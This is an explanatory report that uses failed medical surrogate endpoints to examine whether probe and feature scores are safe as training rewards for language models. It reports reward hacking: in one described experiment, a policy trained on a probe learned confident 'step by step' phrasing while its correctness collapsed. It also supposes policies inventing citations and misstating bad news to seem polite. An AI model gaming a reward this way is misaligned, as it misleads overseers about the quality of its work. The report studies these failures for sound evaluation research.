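High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries cholesterol away from tissues, including artery walls. People with more HDL cholesterol have less heart disease. Sviridov (2014), in *High-Density Lipoprotein*, notes that this correlation is about as strong and consistent as the one between low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol and increased heart disease. Drugs had lowered LDL cholesterol with great success, so drug companies looked for a way to raise HDL.

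A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to others, including LDL. Interest in blocking it with a drug began with the observation that some Japanese families with mutations in the CETP gene had high HDL and low LDL, according to Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. Torcetrapib was the first CETP-blocking drug to reach a large outcome trial.

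The trial, ILLUMINATE, randomly assigned 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or to atorvastatin alone. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, both of which should have helped. But cardiovascular events rose by 25% and deaths by 58% (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years. They stopped after a median of 550 days, when the absolute increases were 1.2 percentage points in cardiovascular events and 0.4 in deaths, as *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports.

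The leading explanation is that torcetrapib had a toxic effect unrelated to CETP. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, raised the hormone aldosterone and lowered potassium. It also raised blood pressure in rats, which don't have CETP, so at least that effect can't have come from blocking CETP. *Obicetrapib*, a review of the drug class, says that none of the later drugs had the features responsible for these effects, and that all have had favorable safety profiles. In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in patients' blood. Torcetrapib had changed the levels of 200 of the 986 proteins measured. Genetic data suggested that the changes in four of them would raise blood pressure.

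Higher blood pressure can't explain all of the harm. Patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), and deaths from noncardiovascular causes also seemed to rise. Patients with an unusually large fall in potassium had a higher risk of death, which fits an effect through aldosterone better than one through blood pressure alone.

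Sviridov doubts that toxicity can explain the result. If HDL and LDL affect risk as strongly as the correlations suggest, the changes in cholesterol should have prevented most of the events. A toxic effect would have had to add about 125% to the risk to cancel that benefit and still leave a 25% increase. This is a good argument against combining a toxic drug with protective HDL. But if HDL doesn't protect, toxicity only has to cancel the benefit of lower LDL. Atorvastatin had already brought patients' LDL below 100 mg/dL, so a 25% fall was less than 25 mg/dL. Nurmohamed and colleagues put the usual benefit at about 22% lower risk for each 38.67 mg/dL:

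expected risk from lower LDL = 0.78^(25/38.67) ≈ 0.85

increase needed from other effects = 1.25 / 0.85 ≈ 1.47

On these numbers, the drug's other effects need only have raised events by about 47% at most. That is still a large increase, but it is much easier to believe than 125%.

Later drugs that block CETP make it possible to separate the two explanations, because they raise HDL without torcetrapib's toxicity.

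| Drug | HDL cholesterol | Other cholesterol | Heart outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | up 72% | LDL down 25% | 25% more cardiovascular events |
| Dalcetrapib | up more than 30% | LDL almost unchanged | no clear difference |
| Evacetrapib | up 133% | LDL down 31% | no difference after about 2 years |
| Anacetrapib | up 104% | non-HDL down 18% | 9% fewer coronary events after about 4 years |

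In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found that evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, but 12.9% of patients taking it had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% taking a placebo. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* describes a trial of 30,449 people in which anacetrapib did reduce coronary events, by 9%. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by 17 mg/dL. The rule for LDL predicts about 10% fewer events from a fall of that size, so the fall could account for almost all of the benefit, with little or none coming from the rise in HDL.

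Genetic studies also support the LDL explanation. Variants that raise HDL alone don't lower the risk of heart disease, while variants in the CETP gene lower the risk about as much as their effect on LDL would predict. Giammanco, Noto and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond*, describe a mutation that raises HDL by reducing how much cholesterol the liver takes up from it. Carriers have a 79% higher risk of coronary heart disease. Nurmohamed and colleagues have an interest in the LDL explanation because their affiliations include a company developing a CETP drug to lower LDL, but much of the genetic evidence comes from other groups.

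Sviridov's explanation is that the level of HDL is a poor guide to how much cholesterol is moving through it. The level can rise because more cholesterol is leaving the tissues or because less is reaching the liver. In untreated people, high HDL may often mean that removal is working well. Drugs that block CETP, however, raise HDL by closing one of the routes through which cholesterol leaves it.

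Torcetrapib probably harmed patients through its toxic effects, and raising HDL did nothing to offset them. If a marker doesn't cause the disease, that can explain why a treatment that improves the marker fails to help, but not by itself why the treatment kills patients.

The old correlation also persisted in people taking the drug. In one imaging trial, torcetrapib patients with the largest rises in HDL had the least growth of plaque in their arteries, but this was only an association among individuals, and most treated patients showed no reduction in plaque. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes another imaging trial in which HDL rose 52% but the thickness of artery walls did not improve overall.

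The feature for advice to check a recent source would be the equivalent for a feature score, if nobody wanted that advice. Training could raise the score on every reply without improving any of them. The score could still predict approval among the trained policy's replies, because the better ones would still have more of the feature.

### One path among several: the anemia trials

Healthy kidneys make a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells. When kidneys fail, patients become anemic: they have too little hemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Epoetin and darbepoetin, manufactured versions of the hormone, reduce the need for blood transfusions. Kidney patients with higher hemoglobin also tend to live longer, so researchers asked whether raising hemoglobin close to normal would help patients more than correcting only part of the deficit.

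In *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Who Are Receiving Hemodialysis and Epoetin* (1998), Besarab, Bolton and colleagues gave epoetin to 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. One group had a target hematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) of 42%, which is normal, and the other had a target of 30%. The investigators stopped the trial when 183 patients had died in the normal-target group and 150 in the lower-target group. The difference was not statistically conclusive, but the higher target was unlikely to prove better.

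Within each group, patients with higher hematocrits died less often. An analyst who looked at either group alone would probably have recommended raising everyone's hematocrit, but the comparison between the groups suggested the opposite. Sicker patients tend to respond less to epoetin, which would produce the pattern within each group even if a higher hematocrit did not improve survival.

CHOIR tested the higher target in people with chronic kidney disease who were not yet on dialysis. In *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006) assigned 1,432 patients to a hemoglobin target of either 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the higher-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group. The risk was 34% higher in the higher-target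 group, with a confidence interval from 3% to 74%. Quality of life improved by about the same amount in both groups.

Both groups in CHOIR took epoetin, so the trial compares a moderate effort to raise hemoglobin with a more aggressive one. The higher-target group received nearly twice as much of the drug, about 11,200 units a week instead of 6,300, but its hemoglobin still averaged only about 12.6 g/dL.

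*A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009), known as TREAT, compared darbepoetin at a hemoglobin target of 13 g/dL with a placebo in 4,038 patients. Patients in the placebo group received darbepoetin only if their hemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. Deaths and cardiovascular events were about equally common in both groups overall, but strokes were nearly twice as common in the darbepoetin group, with 101 compared with 53 in the placebo group. Patients in the darbepoetin group needed fewer transfusions, and their fatigue improved modestly. A patient who badly wanted to avoid transfusions might accept the higher risk of stroke, so whether the treatment worked depends partly on the choice of outcome.

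Anemia is only one of many problems in kidney disease, and correcting it doesn't fix the others. As DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, outcomes that matter to patients often reflect several factors, so we should expect a smaller effect from any treatment. Ciani and colleagues describe a similar case in diabetes. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar, but it increased hospital admissions for heart failure and didn't reduce cardiovascular risk.

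This explains why higher hemoglobin brought so little benefit, but it doesn't explain the strokes. More red cells make blood thicker, and high doses of these drugs may promote clotting or raise blood pressure. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of hemoglobin from the effect of the dose in these trials, because doctors gave the largest doses to patients whose hemoglobin was hardest to raise. In TREAT, patients who responded poorly to their first doses later received more of the drug and had more deaths and cardiovascular events, but they may also have been sicker to begin with.

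A feature score for politeness could fail in the same way. Training for a little more politeness might remove replies that people find rude, while further training might fill replies with apologies and leave less room for the answer. The score would also be hard to raise on some prompts, because no polite wording can make bad news welcome, and there the optimizer might push the policy toward misstating the news.

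### When a treatment changes what the marker means

Osteoporosis makes bones thin and easy to break, and people with denser bones have fewer fractures. Fluoride stimulates the cells that build bone. In *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis*, Riggs, Hodgson and colleagues (1990) gave 202 women either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. All the women had already had a spinal fracture, and all took calcium.

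Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, very large gains for an osteoporosis treatment. But the women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains. In ordinary bone, more mineral usually means more strength, but fluoride enters the mineral crystals and changes the structure of new bone, so the bone can be dense and still break easily. Fluoride also seems to have shifted mineral from one kind of bone to another. Density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone, though spine scans alone would have made the treatment look very successful.

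The dose may have mattered too. Pak, Sakhaee and colleagues (1995), in *Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporosis with Slow-Release Sodium Fluoride*, used a lower dose in a form that the body absorbs slowly, and reported fewer new spinal fractures. Some fluoride treatments may therefore help patients, but the result from Riggs and colleagues shows that we can't judge them by bone density alone.

A policy can make the same kind of substitution in text. Suppose a feature responds to citations, and nearly all the cited sources in the original data were real. A policy trained on that feature could learn to invent citations. The feature would still detect citations correctly, but they would no longer indicate a well-supported answer.

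Fluoride changes the bone that the scan measures, but other drugs change the reading without changing the disease. Finasteride, which shrinks an enlarged prostate, roughly halves the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. It does this in men with and without cancer, so a reading of 2.5 in a man taking finasteride means about the same as 5 in a man who isn't, and doctors are supposed to double the number.

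Finasteride and similar drugs lower PSA readings, so doctors who don't correct for the drug can diagnose prostate cancer late. *Association of Treatment With 5α-Reductase Inhibitors With Time to Diagnosis and Mortality in Prostate Cancer* (Sarkar, Parsons and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of about 81,000 US veterans with the disease. The median time from the first high PSA reading, corrected for the drug, to diagnosis was 3.6 years among men who had been taking one of these drugs and 1.4 years among other men. After 12 years, 13% of the men on these drugs had died of prostate cancer, compared with 8% of the others. The men were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap in deaths may have other causes, but an extra delay of about two years is about what one would expect if doctors did not correct the lowered readings.

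The antibiotic trimethoprim can make kidney function look worse than it is. Doctors judge how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The kidneys also pump some creatinine directly into the urine, and trimethoprim blocks the pump, so blood creatinine rises even if the kidneys are filtering as well as before.

A live model's score can shift in the same way during training, but it is harder to correct. Doubling the PSA reading of a man on finasteride works because the drug lowers most men's readings by a similar factor. Training could shift the score by different amounts for different kinds of reply, and the shift could grow as training continues.

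### Why LDL cholesterol became a trustworthy surrogate

Some surrogates have proved reliable. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HIV, where a fall in the amount of virus in the blood reliably predicts slower disease progression and a lower risk of AIDS. LDL cholesterol is a closer comparison to the failures above because researchers studied it alongside HDL, in the same disease and often with the same drugs.

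The most persuasive evidence is that very different treatments give similar results. Statins slow the production of cholesterol in the liver, ezetimibe reduces its absorption from the gut, and drugs that block a protein called PCSK9 help the liver remove LDL from the blood. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Ray, who has led several cholesterol trials, says that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. Each drug has its own side effects, and so its own value of d in the equation. It is unlikely that five unrelated sets of side effects would all protect the heart, and even less likely that they would do so in proportion to the fall in LDL.

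Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Nurmohamed and colleagues describe an analysis of 102,837 people, with a further check in 189,539, that compared variants in the CETP gene with variants in the genes that encode the targets of statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 drugs. For the same reduction in LDL and related particles, variants in all of these genes lowered cardiovascular risk by about the same amount.

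A surrogate as well supported as LDL should predict a trial's result in advance. Inclisiran lowers LDL by stopping the liver from making PCSK9, and doctors were prescribing it before its large outcome trials had finished. In early November 2026, Ray said that its benefit should follow from the fall in LDL. Later that month, initial results from one of those trials showed that inclisiran reduced major cardiovascular events, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026).

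Similar evidence for a feature score would come from training runs that raised it by several methods, with people's approval rising in proportion each time.

Even LDL is not a reliable surrogate for every drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL and increased deaths. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by 31%, but the trial's confidence interval rules out a reduction in cardiovascular events of more than 9%. Nurmohamed and colleagues attribute this result to the short follow-up, which is plausible because the benefit of lowering LDL depends on how long the reduction lasts. A developer who checks human approval too early could make the opposite mistake and miss a harm that takes time to appear.

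Strong evidence that a marker causes disease may also not be enough to make it a reliable surrogate. Genetic studies have long supported lipoprotein(a), a relative of LDL, as a cause of heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that, in a trial of more than 8,300 people, the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78% but made no difference to cardiovascular events. Ray still thinks that lipoprotein(a) causes heart disease. He suggests that lowering it may help only people who have even higher levels, have other uncontrolled risks, or take the drug for longer. The genetic studies compare people whose levels have differed since birth, whereas everyone in the trial already had cardiovascular disease when they joined.

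## Checking the score against human judgments of single outputs

Before training on a feature score, a developer should check how well it predicts human approval of the starting model's replies, just as a medical marker should predict the outcome in untreated patients before it is worth a trial. The developer samples pairs of replies to prompts from the intended use, asks the chosen group of people to judge them, and compares their judgments with the scores. This test takes little compute because it needs no training run, and a score that fails it needs no further testing.

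### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

*Held-out accuracy* is the share of judged pairs not used to build the score in which the preferred reply scores higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half, so a score that is the same for every reply gets 50%. At an accuracy of about 60%, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 8,000 pairs and about 10 points with 100.

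Small mistakes in the test can change a score far more than sampling error does. The evaluator that Kirin withdrew fell from about 95% accuracy to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second instead of first. A separate linear probe reached 84.5% because some of the test examples came from pairs it had trained on, and it fell to about 61% once Kirin stopped splitting pairs between the training and test sets. In a third case, cutting off the ends of long conversations removed the replies themselves, which left 7.7% of the test pairs identical and made the score look worse than it was.

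If people approve or reject single replies instead of comparing them, the usual measure is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen approved reply scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose two approved replies score 0.9 and 0.6, and two rejected replies score 0.7 and 0.2. The approved reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, whereas random scores would give 0.5 on average.

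AUROC is usually computed by comparing replies to different prompts, which can make a score look more useful than it is. A score that is merely higher on easy prompts, where most replies are good, can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't separate good from bad replies to the same prompt. Only comparisons within a prompt matter for training, so a developer should also compute accuracy or AUROC separately for each prompt and average the results.

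*Calibration* concerns the size of the score gaps. A score is calibrated if, among pairs where it implies a 73% chance that people prefer reply A, people do prefer A 73% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the common summary, expected calibration error, which groups pairs into bins by predicted probability:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |actual preference rate − average predicted probability|

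If the predicted rate is 90% and the actual rate is 80% for half the pairs, and the predictions for the other half are exactly right, the average error is 5 points. Training responds to the size of score gaps, so gaps that are too large push the policy too hard toward small or doubtful improvements.

Calibration is fairly easy to fix. *WildReward* (2026) converts score gaps to probabilities with σ(a · gap + b), fitting a and b on half of a benchmark's pairs, and the calibration error on the other half was below 3 points. Without such a step, the error can be very large. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a baseline model with 69.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 26.7 points. But good calibration means little by itself, since a score that always implies 50% can be perfectly calibrated.

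### Agreement between raters as a ceiling

Raters disagree, so no score can match every verdict. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound on accuracy, and its own model reaches 65.7%. The simple noise model that gave a ceiling of about 75% for Anthropic's conversation data would give about 83% here, which would leave the paper's model more room to improve.

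With more raters per pair, a developer can measure how much the raters disagreed on each pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes on each pair and estimates the ceiling as the average share of raters on the winning side, which is 74.1%. The paper describes this as one rater's agreement with the other four, but the formula counts the rater's own vote, which overstates agreement on close calls. A 3–2 split counts as 60% agreement, even though none of the five raters agrees with a majority of the other four.

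A score can also legitimately beat that ceiling if the target is the majority verdict, because any one rater is often in the minority. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for different levels of agreement, which is sensible because errors on unanimous pairs are much more worrying than errors on 3–2 splits.

### Breakdowns by topic, length and style

An average can also hide a topic on which the score barely works. *DualEval* (2026) compared a public reward model with people's choices between chatbot replies. The model picked the reply people preferred in 71% of math pairs but only 57% of coding pairs. With 195 coding pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the model may have done little better than guessing on coding.

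Accuracy can also differ between groups of raters. Galatolo and Beloucif examined activations on PRISM, which records its raters' locations and ages. In pretrained models, preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average activations. In tuned versions of those models, the difference was much smaller or absent. They conclude that tuning a model to one set of preferences makes it a poor predictor of others. A developer whose users differ from the usual annotators should therefore test activations from the pretrained model as well.

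Length and style need special attention because a policy can change them easily. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat with an existing reward model. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

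The RM-Bench benchmark repeats this comparison on a large scale. Each correct and incorrect reply comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups. The table shows accuracy for a reward model trained on ordinary preference data in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) and for two models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

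| Reward model | Correct reply has the richer style | Same style | Incorrect reply has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first model averages 67%, but when style and correctness conflict, it picks the correct reply 42.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues raised that figure to 56.6% by giving some training pairs more weight than others, which lowered the score in the first column by 14 points.

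RM-Bench tests correctness and not approval, so a score that correctly predicted people's taste for well-formatted wrong answers would do badly on it.

### What a pass establishes

A score that does well on all of these measures has a strong individual-level association with approval. This result holds for the raters, prompts and kinds of reply in the sample. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that it can mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from those tested.

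A reward model's accuracy is often a weak guide to how training will go. *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks and the performance of policies trained with them. On at least one of those benchmarks, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to see. *RewardBench 2* (2025) covers a wider range. Among eight reward models built on strong models closely related to the policy, the least accurate (55.5%) produced the best policy in reinforcement learning, with a score of 60.7, while the most accurate (68.5%) produced one that scored 59.8. All eight policies scored within 1.2 points of one another, so the ranking may be noise, but a 13-point difference in accuracy had no visible effect on policy performance.

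### A probe that passed and then failed as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report that a probe was nearly perfect on a test, but a training run that used it failed. The task was arithmetic, so the true endpoint was correctness rather than human approval. In each problem, the model had to combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program called the verifier gave 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one, and 0 otherwise.

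The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was fine-tuned on worked examples and then trained for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained a linear probe on its activations at the marker that ends its written reasoning, just before the answer. The probe predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.98.

The result held up under most of the checks above. The researchers kept all solutions to a problem on the same side of the train-test split. Among solutions to the same problem, the AUROC still averaged 0.93. A probe trained at random positions in the reasoning reached only 0.56. The average score was also within 0.4 percentage points of the model's overall accuracy, although that is a weaker requirement than calibration at every level of the score.

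The probe also helped choose between finished solutions. When the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the researchers kept the one with the highest probe score, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. On the half of the problems where the probe's confidence was highest, 98% of the chosen answers were correct.

They then ran two more training runs of 100 steps each, with the probe's score as the only reward. Run A started from the verifier-trained model, whose solutions had supplied the probe's training data. Run B started from the earlier model, which had only been fine-tuned on examples. The verifier still graded the solutions, but its grades did not affect training.

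| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe score | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, both measures improved slightly over the first 20 steps, so a developer who checked only then would have seen no problem. In run B, the verifier's grades fell almost immediately. The final figures overstate accuracy because the verifier gives partial credit for wrong answers. In a later evaluation, the share of the model's first answers that were correct had fallen from 55.0% to 23.6% after run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% after run B.

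The policy from run B learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of marker in the reasoning, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and words of verification such as "perfect". In the model trained with the verifier, 15% of solutions had at least three of them, and the number of markers had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After run B, every solution had at least three, and the correlation was close to zero. For example, when the policy was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

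Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe had picked up the style of correct solutions and not the mathematics. That seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.32 between style and correctness is much too weak to produce an AUROC of 0.98. On ordinary solutions, the probe must also have been using other information. Style was more likely one of several things that raised the score, and by far the easiest for the policy to produce. Choosing the best of 16 solutions did much less damage because it only used solutions the model already wrote, and in those, good style and correct arithmetic still tended to go together.

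The activations may also have shifted. The researchers took them from a copy of the policy that they held fixed during each round of training and updated to the latest version between rounds. Over a whole run, this is close to using the live model, so part of the rise could come from changes in the model that processes the outputs.

The reward runs used one small model and one training algorithm. At 1.5 billion parameters, the probe was about as accurate (AUROC 0.974) and choosing among 16 solutions still helped by 8.6 points, but the researchers did not repeat the reward runs at that size. Approval may also fail less visibly than arithmetic, since confident, methodical phrasing might persuade a hurried rater but can't make a false equation like 84 = 25 true.

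### Steering before and after training

A probe can predict correctness from a direction in activation space that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To test whether the model used the probe's direction, Yeung and Ramaswamy *steered* the model by adding that direction to its activations at the end of the reasoning and letting it continue. They compared the result with that of adding a random direction of the same size.

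Before the reward runs, pushing the model along the direction later used as the reward changed its accuracy on 97 partly finished solutions by −7 to +2 points relative to a random direction, depending on the strength of the push. After run A, the middle strength gave +8 points. At that strength, a different direction that also predicted correctness but had not been the reward gave −1.5 points. The researchers take this as evidence that training made the rewarded direction partly control the answer.

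The numbers only weakly support that. With about 100 solutions, the gap between 25.3% accuracy with the probe's direction and 17.0% with the random one could easily be due to chance. Accuracy without steering was 23.7%, so most of the gap came from the random direction lowering accuracy. At the highest steering strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

### Variants that kept the verifier

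Yeung and Ramaswamy also proposed three ways to use the probe in training without letting it replace the verifier.

One reward design multiplies the verifier score by the probe score, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. Accuracy on first answers was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the verifier alone, and there was no collapse. The protection is incomplete, because a correct solution with a probe score of 0.05 still earns less than a wrong one with a probe score of 1.

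Another uses the probe to choose which solutions affect training. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, the probe picks four, and the verifier supplies the reward for those four. Accuracy was 59.8%. The average number of answers per solution fell from 1.83 to 0.91. The researchers describe this as committing early, but an average below one means that some solutions contained no answer.

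Neither the 2.8-point gain from multiplying nor the 1.5-point gain from selecting is statistically reliable. The test set had 8,000 solutions but only 500 problems, and solutions to the same problem are not independent. When the researchers counted one solution per problem, the gain from multiplying had a p-value of about 0.18, and the gain from selecting was not significant either.

The remaining variant uses the probe as a *baseline*, the reference level against which training judges each reward:

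advantage of solution i = verifier's reward for i − average probe score of the other solutions

The average doesn't depend on solution i, so in expectation it doesn't change which solutions training favors, and the policy gains nothing by raising its probe scores. This argument is sound, but the researchers wrote the code for the experiment and did not run it.

They conclude that, in general, a probe is safer the less it directly drives training. With so few runs, that is only a reasonable hypothesis. It is also harder to apply to approval, because all three variants need a verifier for every solution. For approval, a human would have to judge every reply, which is the expense a feature score is supposed to avoid.

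### A similar failure with autoencoder features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a related failure in robotics that involved no training. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot, and found features associated with success in a small pilot. They then had the model propose several short action sequences in simulation and carried out the one with the highest feature score. The selected sequences scored much higher than random choices, but the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes. The model succeeded in all four without intervention, and in three with the researchers' sampling method but no selection by features.

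Four episodes are far too few to estimate a success rate. Selecting sequences at random, or by random features, also succeeded in one episode out of four, so the test gives no evidence that these features were worse than random ones. It does show that features can be associated with success and easy to increase without helping the robot succeed.

### Checks that could have exposed the confound

An easy precaution is to compare the score with a predictor that uses only simple properties of the text. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a probe that detected a model's cheating almost perfectly. A simple text search did equally well, because the model cheated by copying a number from the prompt. In the arithmetic experiment, however, this comparison would probably have been falsely reassuring. The probe predicts correctness far better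 than a count of the markers does, so it would have seemed to depend little on style.

Researchers can also remove surface properties from the activations statistically. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied a probe for dubious claims about research methods. The dubious claims were systematically shorter than the plausible ones, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81. After the researchers removed the direction that tracked length, the probe's AUROC on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so the probe had relied partly on length. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) removes seven surface features, including counts of words, digits and arithmetic symbols. It warns that the correction misses nonlinear and unmeasured cues, can remove useful information along with the style, and may stop working when the kind of text changes. The last limitation matters here because training a policy on the score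 changes the kind of text it produces.

A more informative test breaks the link between style and quality in the data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, which can reach nearly 100% accuracy just by detecting the format of benchmark questions. The researchers therefore wrote both test prompts and ordinary prompts in benchmark and non-benchmark formats, so that format no longer revealed which kind of prompt it was.

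For approval, the equivalent is to show people pairs of replies that differ mainly in one feature of style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each reply to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

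On average, reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39% of the pairs. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, because people liked the lists too. People have to judge the pairs because a developer who assumed that formatting was irrelevant would have counted the reward models' preference for lists as an error. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the exaggerated style always lost, disagreement fell only to 32.5%.

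In the arithmetic experiment, the most revealing test would compare correct solutions in plain prose with wrong solutions full of confident phrases. The model trained with the verifier had already produced some of the latter. About 3,100 of its 8,000 solutions were wrong, and one in eight of those, nearly 400, had at least three of the markers. With an AUROC of 0.98, the probe must have ranked many of them correctly, so rewritten examples would be a harder test. Solutions from run B averaged 4.3 markers, up from 2.0 before, and a developer could imitate that by adding every marker on the list to wrong solutions. If those outscored plain correct solutions, the probe would not be safe to use as a reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggested a related remedy, training the probe on solutions rewritten in neutral prose, but did not try it.

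Matched pairs test only the features that someone has thought of. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one probe passed three tests for specific confounds almost perfectly. But when true and false statements came with the same instructions to the model, its AUROC was 0.17, far worse than guessing. The arithmetic policies also raised the score in more than one way. In run B, the policy gave a single early answer after its confident phrases. In run A, it wrote many answers one after another, which a test of confident phrases would not have covered.

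## Testing whether the score accounts for the effect of training

The arithmetic probe predicted correctness almost perfectly, but training on it more than halved the model's accuracy. Checking a score against the starting model's outputs can't rule out such a failure, because training changes the outputs. A developer can learn more by doing a small training run, having people judge outputs from before and after it, and checking whether the change in the score accounts for the change in approval.

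### Prentice's criteria

Under the strict definition proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989), a measurement is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. The surrogate must therefore "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint.

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write Prentice's working conditions in terms of three variables. For a training run, Z is 0 for the starting model and 1 for the trained one, S is an output's feature score, and T is 1 if a person approves of the output and 0 otherwise. There are four conditions:

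- Training changes approval: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- Training changes the score: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The score predicts approval: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- Among outputs with the same score, approval doesn't depend on which model wrote them: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The first three conditions are easy to meet and prove little. The arithmetic probe met all three, with correctness in place of approval. The fourth condition is decisive and requires that people be equally likely to approve of two outputs with the same score when one comes from the starting model and the other from the trained model. The arithmetic probe failed this condition badly, because high-scoring solutions were nearly always correct before the reward runs and mostly wrong by the end.

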